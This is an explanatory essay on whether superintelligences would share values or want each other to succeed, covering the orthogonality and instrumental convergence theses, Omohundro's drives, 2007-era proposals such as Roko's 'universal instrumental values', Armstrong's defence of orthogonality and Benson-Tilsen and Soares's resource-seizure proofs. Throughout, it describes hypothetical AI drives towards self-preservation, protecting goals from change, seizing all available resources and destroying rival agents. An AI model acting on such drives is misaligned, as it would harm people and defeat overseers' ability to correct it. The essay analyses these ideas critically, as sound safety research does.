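# Would Superintelligences Share Values and Care About Each Other's Optimisation? The Arguments and the Formal Evidence

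## What it means for one superintelligence to value another's optimisation

A superintelligence is an agent far better than humans at finding actions that achieve its goals, across nearly all domains. Since about 2007, writers on artificial intelligence have argued over what such an agent would want, and much of the argument is about what it would want as a means to its goals. Whatever its goals, an agent will probably achieve more with more energy, more computing power and a longer life. If so, two superintelligences with nothing else in common would still pursue many of the same things. That does not by itself show that they would share values, or that either would welcome the other's success or even take an interest in it.

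In this debate, optimisation means steering the world towards outcomes that rank high by some goal. One agent values another's optimisation if it would rather the other did more of it. An agent can want exactly what another wants and still hope that the other fails.

Because no superintelligence exists to observe, the evidence consists of arguments from assumptions about rational agents, proofs about mathematical models of such agents, simulations, and analogies with present AI systems. Those systems may resemble a superintelligence in few of the ways that matter here.

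### Goals as utility functions

Theorists borrow their account of goals from economics. A utility function, U, gives every possible outcome a number, and a higher number means a better outcome by that agent's lights. Since an agent can rarely be sure what its actions will lead to, it weighs each outcome by its probability. The expected utility of a plan π is

EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) × U(o),

summed over all outcomes o. For an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips in existence, a plan with an even chance of 100 paperclips or none has an expected utility of 50, and beats a plan that yields 40 for certain.

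One reason to expect a superintelligence to choose like this is a theorem that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2009) cited in *AGI-08 Talk*. It shows that an agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility can lose resources and get nothing for them. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps paying to travel in a circle. He argued that an AI able to inspect its own design would look for such flaws and remove them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, found this type of argument less convincing. He argued that an agent that does not expect to meet anyone ready to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping some of them, and saves the effort of fixing them. The perfect maximiser is best treated as an idealisation that capable agents have some reason to approach.

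A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants because it helps with something else. The paperclip maker wants paperclips finally and steel instrumentally. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, treats this as a difference of type. Final values are part of the utility function, while instrumental values are features of the plans that score well by it. The paperclip maker's utility function doesn't need a term for steel, and such a term might even get in the way, since the agent could then hoard steel instead of making it into clips.

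### Any goal, similar means

Bostrom put forward two theses that frame most of the later discussion. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. These skills can serve any goal, even counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

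An obvious objection is that there may be moral facts which move anyone who fully understands them, so a sufficiently intelligent agent would end up good. Bostrom answers that an agent could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp those facts. That seems right, but the thesis only concerns which agents are possible, so the superintelligences that people or aliens actually build could still resemble each other. Bostrom (2024) raised this possibility himself in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggesting that, for all anyone knows, almost all failures to give an AI the intended goals might produce AIs that are wrong in the same direction.

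Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, builds on Omohundro's work. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) named four "drives" that self-improving systems would show: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) gave a longer list and defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom's version holds that certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list overlaps heavily with Omohundro's.

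| Drive in Omohundro | Value in Bostrom | Why it helps with almost any goal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-modelling and self-improvement | Cognitive enhancement | A better algorithm improves every later decision |
| Clear goals and rational economic behaviour | Partly covered by cognitive enhancement | Inconsistent choices waste resources |
| Protection of the utility function | Goal-content integrity | A future self with a different goal will not work for the present one |
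| Self-protection | Self-preservation | A chess robot that someone has switched off wins no more games |
| Efficient use of resources | Technological perfection | The same matter and energy yield more of whatever the agent is making |
| Acquisition of resources | Resource acquisition | Space, time, matter and energy are inputs to nearly everything |

The word "drive" can mislead by suggesting an urge. Bostrom remarks that people reliably file their tax returns, and nobody supposes that they feel an urge to. An agent can likewise seek matter without feeling an urge, because its best plan requires some.

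Convergence is also a claim about most goals, not all. Arbital gives a semi-formal definition that considers the utility functions a short computer program can express and the best plan for each. A strategy is convergent if at least 90% of those plans include it. The 90% threshold is arbitrary, and later work replaced such intuitive estimates with theorems about a quantity called POWER. An agent that aims to use as few resources as possible is an exception. Modest goals are a less reliable exception. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, so long as it had nothing better to do.

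Most of Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition concerns a singleton, a superintelligence with no serious rival. A world with two superintelligences falls under his qualification that, where there may be others, the reasons for acquisition are "complicated by strategic considerations in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

### Wanting the same kind of thing

Whether superintelligences want the same kinds of thing is a separate question from whether one cares how much another optimises. If the convergence thesis is true, they largely do want the same kinds of thing, at least as means. That would not settle whether either agent cares about the other's success, or whether it wants the other to succeed or fail.

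A distinction from moral philosophy shows why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Derek Parfit called a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone common aims, and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims. Thomas Nagel applied the distinction to reasons, calling a reason agent-relative if its general form includes an essential reference to the person who has it. Egoism, which says that each person has reason to promote his own welfare, is the standard agent-relative theory. Two egoists can agree completely on this principle and still fight over the last seat in a lifeboat. Utilitarianism gives them a common aim because it counts welfare regardless of whose it is.

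Philosophers define the distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral in several incompatible ways, and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2009), in *Normative Reasons and the Agent-neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, found no consensus even on what kind of thing it applies to. Nagel applied it to values as well as reasons, and that use is enough here. "That I have resources" is an agent-relative value because it refers to its holder. "That there be knowledge" is agent-neutral because it does not, so agents who share it want the same outcome.

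Most of the entries in the table refer to the agent itself. The agent wants its own survival, its own goal kept intact, and matter under its own control. Two agents that both value "that I have the matter" share a value in one sense but want incompatible things. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argued that if others have resources, a system has a motive to take them, whether by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder.

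On Arbital's account, a paperclip maximiser wants a future containing powerful intelligences that maximise paperclips, and its own survival is a special case of that. It wants some paperclip maker to control matter, whether or not that is itself. If a second agent has the same final goal, the two have no reason to fight over matter. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes the extreme case, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goals decides to destroy itself so that the stronger can have the universe. So whether a shared desire for resources makes two agents allies or rivals depends mostly on their final goals. Some writers have nevertheless argued since 2007 that shared instrumental goals amount to a shared morality.

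### Indifference, and 100 units of matter

Let V(c) be the highest expected utility that agent A can achieve in a world where agent B has capability c. If V(c) stays the same as B becomes more capable, A is indifferent to B's optimisation. If V(c) rises, A has reason to favour B's optimisation, and if it falls, A has reason to oppose it. This definition counts every way B might matter to A, including those in which A places no value on B's goal. The effect can also change direction as c increases, since a slightly more capable B may be useful to A while an overwhelmingly capable one may be a disaster.

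As an invented example, suppose A's utility is the number of paperclips and B's is the number of staples. There are 100 units of matter, and each unit can make one paperclip or one staple.

In the first case, A holds all 100 units, and B lives on other matter in a region so remote that nothing can pass between them. If B becomes ten times as capable, A still makes 100 paperclips, so A is indifferent to the change. This result depends on the isolation. It would not be enough for B to have no interest in A's neighbourhood because, as Bostrom points out, even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the resources of the wider cosmos to defend that planet and plan for it.

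Now suppose both agents can reach the 100 units, and each gets a share in proportion to its capability. As equals they take 50 each. If B triples its capability, A's share falls to a quarter and A goes from 50 paperclips to 25, a change of −25. A is indifferent to staples, and its loss would matter to it just as much if B were making statues. A might well lose more in a real contest, since fighting also uses up matter. Omohundro's firm, Self-Aware Systems (2009), described rivals that each make themselves so complicated that the other must waste resources keeping track of them. Both sides lose resources this way, which gives both a reason to prefer peace.

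Peace lets the agents trade. Suppose each securely owns 50 units. B invents a process that makes two paperclips from one unit, and sells it to A for 10 units. A makes 80 paperclips from its remaining 40 units, 30 more than it would have made without the trade. B now has 60 units and makes 60 staples. A's gain depends on its ownership being secure. If the improvement that let B invent the process also lets it seize A's 50 units with little loss to itself, A ends up with nothing. Arbital rejects respect for property as a convergent strategy for this reason, since trade may yield more paperclips than doing nothing but fewer than taking everything.

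Finally, suppose B also values paperclips slightly, so that its utility is the number of staples plus 0.1 times the number of paperclips. This doesn't change the contest for matter. B gets 1 from a unit of matter made into a staple and 0.1 from a unit made into a paperclip, so it makes only staples and still has a net gain of 0.9 from each unit it takes from A. B's growth is therefore still bad for A, which loses 25 as before.

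The weight of 0.1 matters when B can help A by giving up little, because B will now give up one staple for anything more than ten paperclips. If the agents again have secure holdings of 50 units each but cannot enforce a sale, B can still send A the new process by giving up one staple. This would raise A's output from 50 paperclips to 100, which is worth 5 staples to B, so B sends it. If the weight were zero, B would keep the process and A's output would stay at 50.

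These results depend on B valuing every staple equally. If each additional staple mattered less to B than the last, even a small weight on paperclips could protect A from getting none. With a utility of ln(staples) + 0.1 × ln(paperclips) and control of all 100 units, B would turn about 9 of them into paperclips. This is still much worse for A than the 50 it had as B's equal.

### Where a positive sign could come from

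The most straightforward reason for one superintelligence to value another's optimisation is that they share final values, though the example suggests that a small overlap may not be enough. If the orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence alone does not produce the overlap, but something else might. Bostrom speculates that there may be attractors, sets of values towards which agents with different starting points move, and that advanced societies able to redesign themselves might drift to one. A reply, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, objects that this view rests on assumptions about motivation and convergent thinking that need better support.

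Agents can trade and make agreements without sharing any final values, though doing so may lead them to share some. An agent that nobody trusts misses out on deals. Bostrom observes that it could make keeping its commitments a new final goal and let others verify the change. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a harsher variant, in which an agent makes itself value retribution, even when this harms the agent itself, and shows potential attackers the change to deter them. These are exceptions to the rule that agents protect their goals from change, and they arise only because other agents exist.

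Correlated decisions could give A a stake in how much B controls, even if A can't reach B. If two agents reason alike, their choices will tend to match without any contact between them. In a footnote, Bostrom considers an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose, and so might act altruistically towards them. Suppose A turns 10 of its 100 units of matter into staples, and takes this as a sign that the distant B is turning a tenth of its own matter into paperclips. A breaks even if B has 100 units, with 90 paperclips here and 10 there, and gets 190 if B has 1,000. A therefore does better the more B controls, provided A values paperclips wherever they are and this way of reasoning is sound, which decision theorists dispute.

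An agent might also hold optimisation itself as a final value, and want capable agents to succeed at whatever they are trying to do. It would place a positive value on B's optimisation whatever B's goal was. The orthogonality thesis allows for such an agent, but the convergence thesis gives no reason to expect one. The convergence thesis predicts that an agent will value its own effectiveness at its own goal, and A can do that without caring whether B ever makes a staple.

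## A shared morality from shared means, and the first objections, from 2007

Around 2007 and 2008, a few writers noticed that almost any agent wants security, knowledge and control over matter as means. They proposed that an agent should want these things for their own sake, which is close to holding optimisation as a final value. Superintelligences that took this advice would share final values, so one of them might have a reason to welcome another's success.

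### Three proposals

Richard Hollerith called his version "goal system zero". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked this family of ideas in a post, *Invisible Frameworks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), and a comment under it reproduces the main instructions of Hollerith's system. The agent should make the process that carries out its goals more secure and robust. Hollerith expected this to mean sending machines out from Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light and gaining the ability to do vast computations. The agent should also improve its model of reality, mostly through physics and cosmology. The "zero" presumably refers to the lack of any goal beyond these.

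A blogger who wrote as Roko proposed "universal instrumental values". As Yudkowsky reports it, the proposal was that agents ought to adopt as final values whatever a supermajority of agents would pursue as means. This is a procedure for choosing values, though Roko also suggested some specific ones, such as creativity. He thought it gave a more objective morality than the usual catalogues of human goods. But in the comments he called it far too dangerous to base an AI's goals on a brand new philosophical idea, and said he was interested in formalising transhumanism, the movement for transcending human limits through technology.

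Tim Tyler's candidate was "God's utility function", a phrase from the biologist Richard Dawkins. In *God's Utility Function*, Dawkins held that life has no higher purpose than the survival of DNA. Tyler, in his own *God's Utility Function*, answered that living things maximise the production of entropy, roughly the rate at which they turn concentrated energy into waste heat. Organisms seek out sources of order, run on them, and excrete what is left. Trees, for example, grow tall to reach sunlight first, and so degrade it sooner. Tyler preferred this answer because it explains roughly what Dawkins's does and also covers flames and other self-organising systems that have no DNA.

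That describes what life does, but turning it into advice takes a further argument. Tyler, in *Handicapped Superintelligence*, accepted that people could give a superintelligence practically any utility function and that it would probably keep the one it had. But he argued that almost any departure from God's utility function would be a competitive weakness. He illustrated this with a scene from *Superman II* in which the villain notices that Superman cares about humans and attacks him through them. A superintelligence built to look after humans would tend to stay near Earth, because humans travel badly in space, and one day it might meet an alien superintelligence with no such attachment. Hollerith called such attachments "moral contaminants". Tyler thought that if two powerful superintelligences with different goals met, one would probably drive out the other in the end. Later writers developed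 this claim about competition separately.

All three proposals favour expansion, and Tyler took them to be much the same idea, apart from Roko's step of promoting means to ends. But an agent devoted to physics might leave most stars alone once it understood them, while one devoted to increasing entropy would burn them as fast as it could.

They also differ in whether agents that adopted them would be allies. "That energy be degraded" does not refer to the agent that holds it, so two agents with only this final value have a common aim, and each would benefit if the other burned through a star. With goal system zero, it depends on whose security the agent wants. An agent that wants there to be some secure process that studies the universe can merge with another such process or give way to it, but if it wants its own process to be secure, the other is a possible threat, even though both have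 the same goal word for word. *Paperclips can't fight back*, a later post, draws a related connection between instrumental convergence and the ultimate goal of spreading intelligence through the universe. That goal does not refer to its holder either, and an agent that had it would have some reason to favour other intelligent agents, at least until one of them began to wipe out the rest.

In a 2010 LessWrong discussion, one participant described goals of this kind as something like an attractor in "ethics-space". The participant argued that many agents with long-term aims will take control of a great deal of space and matter before they do much else, partly as insurance against hostile aliens. An agent could avoid this by discounting the future or accepting constraints, but would then be less likely to achieve its long-term goal.

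Suppose an agent that discounts future paperclips has 100 units of matter. It can make 100 paperclips now, or spend a year doubling its matter and then make 200. If it values a paperclip next year at 0.9 of a paperclip now, waiting is worth 180 paperclips now, so it waits. If it values next year's paperclip at 0.4, waiting is worth only 80, so it starts making paperclips immediately.

A staple maker with the same choice and the same patience also waits, and for a year nobody could tell the two agents apart by watching them. Then one makes paperclips and the other makes staples. Another participant in the 2010 discussion objected that such goals sounded instrumental, and the example supports the objection, since the agents behave alike for a time but their final values do not change.

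### Pleasure, suffering and the same advice

Roko claimed on his blog that, if the world is as he described it, a very large collection of agents will end up agreeing on the right thing to do. A commenter called Carl denied this, and someone later copied the exchange into the comments on Yudkowsky's post.

Carl imagined agent X, which wants suffering to exceed pleasure by as much as possible, and agent Y, which wants the reverse. Both can use the capabilities on Omohundro's list, but each wants agents with values like its own to have them. Each would prefer that all agents together have less capability if this served its own ends better.

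Suppose Y turns each unit of its capability into a unit of pleasure, and X turns each unit of its own into a unit of suffering. Y's utility is pleasure minus suffering, and X's is suffering minus pleasure. If both have 10 units of capability, each has a utility of 0. If Y has 6 and X has 1, Y's utility is 5 and X's is −5. Y prefers the second world, although its total capability is 7 rather than 20.

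Carl's example refutes Roko's inference, because X and Y want all the same means and agree about nothing that matters to either of them. It doesn't show that superintelligences in general would want to hold each other back, because X and Y are an extreme pair. They want exactly opposite things, so no trade between them could help both. Most pairs of goals aren't like this. A paperclip maker and a staple maker, for example, can both gain from a better manufacturing process.

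Roko replied that he had been ambiguous. He had meant that a great many agents, "each considered in isolation", would reach the same view of how they ought to act.

Roko's answer concedes most of what made the proposal sound like a morality. Two people stranded on separate islands can agree that one ought to secure fresh water. If they share an island with one small spring, they come into conflict by following the same principle. People mostly want a morality for the second situation, and his answer covers only the first. In the earlier terms, he had retreated from a shared agent-neutral value to a shared agent-relative one.

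The list of useful means also changes when the isolation ends. Marcello, another commenter, pointed out that destroying all agents with potentially different goals seems to have instrumental value in general, so it ought to be a candidate for Roko's list. Someone replied in the same thread that animals rarely try to destroy the rest of their own species because they have more productive things to do. That is a fair point about animals, but it makes the matter depend on how much effort destruction takes, and a superintelligence with a much weaker rival might need little. Destroying all other agents could then be good advice for each agent separately, but it would be absurd as a morality for all of them.

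### Why a common means is still a means

Yudkowsky's objection would apply even to an agent with no rivals. He first challenged the word "universal", since no action is useful to every possible mind. For any button, one can describe a mind whose utility function forbids pressing it. The claim is easy to repair, because given some weighting over possible minds, a supermajority would press some buttons, such as one that provides free energy.

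The repaired version still implies that an agent should do strange things. Nearly every intelligent agent finds travel useful, so travel should become a final value, and the agent should drive around without a destination. Yudkowsky suspected that Roko had missed this because he considered only means that humans already find appealing. Creativity sounds like a worthy purpose and driving a car doesn't, but Roko had stated no rule that would include creativity and exclude driving.

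Yudkowsky also accused the proposal of double-counting expected utility. For example, an agent might have 10 units of steel, each of which makes one paperclip, and a utility equal to the number of paperclips. Using all the steel gives the agent a utility of 10, and keeping it all gives 0. The steel's value to the agent is just the value of the paperclips it will become, so adding the two together would count the same utility twice.

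If steel is promoted to a final value, utility becomes the number of paperclips plus the number of units of steel. The agent can turn its 10 units of steel into 10 paperclips or keep the steel, and either choice gives a utility of 10. If manufacturing reduces that total at all, the agent will keep the steel and never make another paperclip. An agent that foresees this while it still cares only about paperclips will refuse the promotion, because it would end paperclip production.

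This calculation does not include the number of other agents that want steel. That number could matter as a fact about the world, but it would usually be a disadvantage to the agent, because a million other agents seeking steel make it harder to get.

Yudkowsky granted that Roko's proposal had some of the objectivity Roko wanted. Once someone fixes the weighting over minds and the categories of action, everyone who asks how many agents do a certain thing should get the same answer. But the amount of health in a given region is objective in the same way, and Roko was not willing to base morality on that. Yudkowsky compared him with the Pebblesorters, imaginary creatures who care only about making heaps with a prime number of pebbles. If someone shows them that 91 is 7 times 13, they will stop valuing heaps of 91. The arithmetic is objective, but only those who already care about primes would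 change what they value because of it. Similarly, learning that most agents find travel useful would give a paperclip maximiser no reason to change its utility function.

One commenter tried to save the proposal with a self-referential definition, under which an action is moral if a supermajority of the agents who accept that definition consider it moral. Agents who accepted the definition could not then knowingly go on disagreeing. But the commenter saw that they might all come to approve of torture and continue to do so, since the definition gives them nothing to check their agreement against.

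Roko first responded that Yudkowsky had set the standard too high. If a theory is objectively right only when every possible computing machine would assent to it, then no theory is, because someone can always build a machine that outputs "I disagree" to everything. Another commenter similarly argued that a broken calculator does not disprove mathematics. These are good defences of moral truth, but they don't support the prediction that superintelligences will agree, since superintelligences might be the machines that don't assent. After long thought, Roko wrote that the criticism was largely correct, and that finding universality compelling is itself a preference an agent could reject.

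Yudkowsky traced that preference to people's instinctive belief that a valid argument should persuade anyone. An AI that humans trained or copied from themselves might well inherit it. Several superintelligences could then share values mainly because of their origins, not their intelligence.

### Whether reflection would change the ends

A bolder view is that minds which reason well enough end up with the same final values, whatever they began with. In the LessWrong discussions, Will Newsome conjectured that general intelligences with no common heritage would probably converge on some mixture of altruism, egalitarianism, curiosity and something like Buddhahood, though he admitted that "Buddhahood" was horribly imprecise. He quickly sketched three reasons. He argued that social creatures play repeated games, which reward cooperation, and that intelligence requires curiosity. He also argued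 that an agent that understands how arbitrarily it acquired its preferences will be less inclined to favour them over anyone else's.

The points about cooperation and curiosity concern means. An agent that wants to make staples can cooperate for as long as that helps it make them, and be curious about whatever is useful for making them. Only the point about arbitrariness could change what an agent ultimately wants. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a stronger version of that point, predicting that a sentient AI would see through its programmed goals by introspection, as Buddhist meditators say they do, and converge on something like goal system zero.

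Tyler answered with Omohundro's point that an agent will protect its goals from change. This seems right for a paperclip maximiser. Even if it knows that an engineer picked paperclips on a whim, it has no reason to stop making them, because its utility function doesn't penalise goals chosen on a whim.

The answer is weaker for agents that don't have a definite utility function to protect. Humans plausibly don't have one. They have habits, half-formed preferences and words such as "fairness" whose meaning they have never settled, and they may have to do philosophy to have a final goal at all. An AI that learned its goals from examples could be in the same position. If its makers showed it one paperclip and asked for more things like that, it would have to decide whether they meant things with the same shape, the same material or the same pattern of dust on the surface. Reflection could help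 settle what its goal was, and nothing in the AI would be trying to prevent that.

Two such agents might not fill the gaps in the same way. One might settle on shape and the other on material, even if both reasoned flawlessly. For them to converge, good reasoning would have to track something outside both agents.

### From moral truths to moral superintelligences

Moral realism, the view that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, would supply such a thing. *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of the orthogonality thesis, spells out an objection on these lines that Bostrom had considered. If more intelligent beings have more true beliefs, a sufficiently intelligent one would learn the moral facts. If beliefs about those facts are motivating by themselves, it would then act morally.

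Even if moral facts exist, several conditions must hold before a superintelligence acts on them. First, it must discover them. It will know more than any human, but not everything, and it will mostly investigate what serves its goals. Still, an agent that has to predict humans would have good reason to study their ethics, so anyone who rejects the argument would be unwise to rely on the superintelligence's ignorance.

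The moral facts must also be agent-neutral to give agents common aims. If egoism is the true moral theory, every superintelligence could learn this, act on it faithfully, and fight all the others for the same matter. A moral truth that only forbids each agent from doing certain things itself might restrain them all, but it would not make any of them want another to succeed.

The belief must also motivate the agent. David Hume held that reason tells an agent how to get what it wants but cannot by itself tell it what to want. Immanuel Kant held that reason imposes requirements of its own. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary of an essay by the philosopher David Chalmers, says that if Kant was right, people will have less control over a superintelligence's values, but the more rational it is, the better its values will be.

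A Kantian, or anyone else who thinks that moral belief always motivates, might say that an agent unmoved by the moral facts has not really grasped them. That may be the right account of moral belief. But a superintelligence could then have a substitute for moral belief that predicted every moral judgement correctly without affecting its motives. It would plan just as well, so the orthogonality thesis would still hold.

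Finally, the moral motive has to outweigh the others. An agent could feel a slight pull towards kindness and a very strong one towards paperclips. If moral facts exist, and each of these four steps has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that a superintelligence acts morally is about 41%. The 80% is invented, and a convinced Kantian would choose a higher number. But to expect every superintelligence to act morally, whatever its design, you have to be nearly certain of all four steps.

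The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from shared means, without relying on moral facts out in the world. In *Reason and Morality* (1978) he argued that every agent needs freedom and well-being to act at all, must therefore claim them as rights, and must, to be consistent, grant the same rights to all other agents. This is a much more careful version of the idea that common needs give a common morality, but it has a similar problem. If I need freedom, it follows that I want you not to interfere with me. It follows that I have a reason not to interfere with you only if we assume that your needs count as reasons for me, and a paperclip maximiser can consistently deny this.

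### Armstrong's defence of orthogonality

Gewirth's argument was among those that prompted Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, to defend the orthogonality thesis explicitly in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He set aside the dispute over moral realism and asked which goals a highly intelligent system could have.

He says the thesis is false if taken literally, because of exceptions like those Bostrom allowed. He therefore defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence.

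He begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. AIXI is impossible to run because it is uncomputable, but we can imagine giving an agent with such powers the task of designing a practical AI with goal G. If the agent could succeed, then a practical AI with goal G can exist, even though its designer can't. Anyone who denies that such an AI can exist for some goal must also hold that a wealthy human society that badly wanted to achieve that goal could not achieve it.

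For AIs of human level, Armstrong points to the range of human motives, which includes those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. He then extends this range with the case of a person with a gun to his head, who will work hard at almost any task. One could build the gunman and the victim into a single system, which would then pursue a goal that its intelligent part held only as a means. Means can become ends in this way, but this is true of any means, whether or not other agents share it.

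He also describes an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate one particular agent's goals, even after that agent is dead. Such an agent places negative final value on another's optimisation. If the orthogonality thesis allows for a superintelligence that wants others to succeed at whatever they attempt, it also allows for an anti-agent.

Armstrong separates two ways in which the thesis might fail for superintelligences. "Incompleteness" is the claim that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. "Convergence" is the stronger claim that all of them would have one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range of human motives today. His case against convergence is that, for the vast majority of goals G, it requires all of the following to be true:

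- A superintelligence with goal G could exist.
- Some entity that has goal G is able to build a superintelligence.
- Every attempt by that entity to build one with goal G fails, and the result has some other goal.
- It fails even if the entity knows about the danger and does all it can to prevent it.

He suspects that the idea of convergence owes much of its appeal to the word "rational". It sounds plausible that all rational beings humans design would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all the highly efficient algorithms they design would accomplish the same task. He adds that someone who expects designers to miss their target has no obvious reason to expect the results to be similar.

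His best argument, to my mind the one a believer in convergence would find hardest to answer, concerns oracles.

An oracle, in Armstrong's sense, is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. If people can build an oracle, they can connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI asks the oracle what would follow from each available option and picks the one that best serves G. The combined system is then a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who denies that such a system is possible must claim that oracles are impossible, even though every superintelligence has to make the same kind of predictions in order to plan.

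A defender of convergence could reply that only a unified mind that understands its own situation as a whole comes to see the moral truth, and that an oracle joined to a simple planner is not such a mind. This reply is coherent, but it gives up the claim that every superintelligence would converge, because the combined system might never become wise and would still take the physical matter.

Armstrong's arguments make it more likely that people could build superintelligences with almost any goal, but he does not claim to have proved it. His arguments also don't show which goals real superintelligences will have. He notes that particular teams will build the first AIs using particular methods, and will probably aim at a narrow part of the space of goals. So superintelligences could share many values because similar people built them in similar ways.

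### Fragile values and converging values

How reassuring similar values are depends on two easily confused questions. One is whether agents that start with slightly different values would agree if they reflected for long enough. The other is whether values are fragile, meaning that a world one agent has optimised intensely would be worth little to another agent whose values differ only slightly. The answers are independent. Agents from a wide range of starting points might all reach the same values through reflection, even though any two that stopped short of full agreement would find each other's ideal worlds nearly worthless. Or reflection might leave small differences that do little harm.

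Two versions of utilitarianism show how fragility can arise. Total utilitarians want the largest sum of welfare, and average utilitarians want the highest welfare per person. Suppose n people share 100 units of resources equally, and a person with r units has a welfare of √r. Each person's welfare is then √(100/n) = 10/√n, and the sum is n × 10/√n = 10√n. The average is highest with one person, while the total keeps rising as people are added.

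| Number of people | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

A superintelligence that maximised the total would choose the bottom row or go beyond it, while one that maximised the average would score that world at a hundredth of its own favourite. If neither could change the number of people, they would agree completely, since more resources would raise both measures. They disagree only when an agent is powerful enough to choose the population, which is a reason to doubt that agents which get on well when modestly capable would still welcome each other's optimisation when very highly capable.

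The best evidence that values converge on reflection comes from humans. People often change their moral views for reasons that would have persuaded their former selves, and they tend to give weight to the views of others who have thought more about a question. This would probably happen less often if reflection led people to unrelated values. But humans share an evolutionary history and mostly learn their morals from one another, so some of the agreement may be conformity, and it is hard to say how far it would extend to a mind that shared neither influence.

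Some moral rules could arise almost anywhere. A society devoted to making paperclips and one devoted to making staples would both benefit from forbidding theft among their members, because widespread theft lowers production. Each could work this out without having met the other. But the rule would serve each society as a means to its own product, and neither would yet have a reason to extend it to the other's matter.

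## Proofs that most goals favour resources and open options, 2015 to 2023

The objections to a shared morality do not affect the claim that most agents want the same means. In 2015 that claim still rested on informal argument and examples such as the chess robot. Over the next few years, several researchers proved versions of it for simple models of agents. Because a proof requires definite assumptions, readers can also check what the claim implies, if anything, about a second agent.

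### A universe of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, describe a universe made up of separate regions. At each step the agent takes one action in each region, and the region's next state depends only on its current state and that action.

The agent also has a stock of resources, which it divides among the regions at every step. Some actions are available only in a region that has received the right resources. An action can use resources up, return them or produce new ones. The term "resource" is broad enough to include technologies. The model can also represent space travel by making actions in a distant region useless until the agent has used the resources needed to get there.

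The agent's utility is a sum over the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the state of region i when the agent stops. The agent picks whichever feasible sequence of actions gives the highest total.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the agent indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same whatever state the region is in. An agent can be indifferent to a region in this sense and still care about the optimisation of other agents there. A paperclip maximiser may place no final value on anything in a distant region but still care a lot about how well the inhabitants defend their steel, which it could make into paperclips.

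The proofs rely on a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that returns all the resources it uses and produces something new at some point. The example given is solar panels, which take energy to build and return it later. Strictly, the definition requires every step to return what it used, so the panels qualify only if building and running them count as one step. A cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin is called a "free lunch".

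Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, and its best plan does not use the resources needed for a cheap lunch there. Adding the lunch to the plan cannot lower the agent's utility, so at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region. Nobody can therefore prove that the agent will leave the region alone, although an equally good plan might do so.

A definite prediction requires that the resources be useful. Let u be the most utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from region i. If a cheap lunch in region i would give the agent the resources for a plan worth more than u in those other regions, every optimal plan takes resources from region i.

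This can hold even if the agent cares somewhat about the region. Let Δ be the difference in value, to the agent, between the best and worst states that region i could be in. Every optimal plan still takes resources from the region if those resources make possible a plan worth more than u + Δ. For example, a paperclip maker might make 100 paperclips without region i and 125 with metal from it. If the worst damage it could do to the region matters to it as much as 10 paperclips, it takes the metal, because 125 is more than 110. If the worst damage matters as much as 30 paperclips, the theorem doesn't apply, and the agent's choice depends on how much damage the mining does.

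Benson-Tilsen and Soares claim that rational agents will tend to seize all available resources, but their theorems guarantee only that the agent takes some. Their support for "all" comes from an example they call the Bit Universe.

### Burning bits

In the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. A bit is 0, 1 or permanently disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which disorders it and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, but it may give the 1s in some regions more weight than those in others.

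Suppose the agent's home region has ten 0s and a weight of 1, and a second region has five 0s and five 1s and a weight of 0. The agent can burn five 0s at home to turn the other five into 1s, for a utility of 5. If it burns all ten bits in the second region instead, it can turn every bit at home into a 1, for a utility of 10. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that, as long as there are enough 0s elsewhere to use the energy, every optimal plan burns all the bits in a region of weight 0, or all but one.

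If the second region has a weight of 0.2, the agent would like the 1s there to survive. But it burns them anyway, because each is worth only 0.2 and burning it lets the agent make a 1 at home, which is worth 1. If the weight is 2, the agent instead burns bits at home to turn the second region's 0s into 1s.

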